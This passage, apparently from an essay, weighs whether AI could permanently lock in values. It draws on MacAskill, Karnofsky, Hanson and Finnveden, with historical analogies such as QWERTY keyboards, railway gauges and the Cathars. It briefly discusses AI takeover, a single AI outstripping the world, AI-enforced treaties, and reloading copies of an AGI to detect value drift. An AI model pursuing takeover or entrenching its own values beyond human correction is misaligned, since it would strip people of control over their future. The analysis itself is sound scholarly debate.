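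MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future is now equally likely to be very good or very bad, a fall of that size would shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other by 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

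MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Even if he is right, two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century. The figure also covers every kind of event, so it is little help in judging whether any particular choice by today's AI developers will last.

### Whether one power has to win

Others who take the argument seriously have admitted that it is underdeveloped. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

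The economist Robin Hanson made a more specific objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He adds that immortality does not put one power in charge, because many immortal beings could go on competing.

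According to Hanson, lasting lock-in requires one power to keep its values stable and defeat everyone else. He thinks only one scenario in the book might achieve this, in which a single AI system suddenly outstrips the rest of the world, and he considers that unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of value drift. An institution run by AGI could reload an earlier copy of the AGI to check whether its values had drifted, which a city cannot do with its founders. The reloaded copy would still have to learn how the world had changed before it could judge, and that learning might change its values too. Using many copies reduces this risk, but it does not help if the same facts change the values of every copy in the same way.

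MacAskill's 2025 essay describes two ways a settlement could last without a single winner, though it does not reply to Hanson directly. Two countries could agree to a treaty that AI systems enforce on both sides, if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. MacAskill thinks this might happen once people settle other star systems, but he acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

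The possibility of a permanent balance of power or a treaty weakens Hanson's claim that one power has to win, but either would preserve less than a single winner could. A permanent balance of power would fix who controls what, but values could keep changing inside each territory. A treaty would also require the parties to agree, and failure to agree kept Australia's railways on different gauges for decades.

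MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead in any case. A three-month lead puts a country 19% ahead of its rival if AI capabilities double every year, but makes it eight times as capable if they double every month. A decisive advantage could therefore come from faster progress everywhere, without the sudden leap by one system that Hanson doubts. But the rival might close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

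In his book, MacAskill recommended international rules to keep any one set of values from taking over too early. Hanson warned that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could itself make the world's values permanent.

### Where the evidence from keyboards stops

Typists kept QWERTY because of switching costs, and nobody stopped them from learning another layout. Some writers nevertheless treat permanent control of the future as a larger version of QWERTY. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that whether AGI or a decentralised form of collective intelligence arrives first, the result will be practically irreversible. He cites David's article on the keyboard and Arthur's work on increasing returns as support.

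Histories of keyboards and gauges support the claim that a design can last for a century or more after the original reason for it has gone, but they don't support extending that claim to millions of years. Lock-in through switching costs can end when a much better alternative or an easier way to switch appears. An institution that enforces a choice can respond to such changes, for example by banning the easier way to switch. Projects like the Bun port may therefore weaken lock-in of the QWERTY kind without making enforcement any harder.

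The history of governments and religions is more relevant to enforcement. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III's crusade against them killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Finnveden and colleagues note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and that Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rulers have sometimes destroyed an alternative for good, but none has stayed in control for close to a million years. The case for permanence depends on AGI removing the causes of these failures, and no historical example can test that.

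Central control can also remove early choices. The Defense Communications Agency ended the ARPANET's first host protocol within months, and Britain's small coal wagons disappeared soon after nationalisation. A government that could preserve an AI specification for ever could also replace it quickly, so the developers' choices would last only if the government wanted to keep them.

Ordinary path dependence could still influence what a government decides to enforce. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might have shaped the very long-term future, if their values survive until the country leads the world in AI and builds them into institutions that AI enforces. An early AI specification might need to last only a few decades to have the same chance. But a government would need a reason to adopt a company's old document instead of writing its own.
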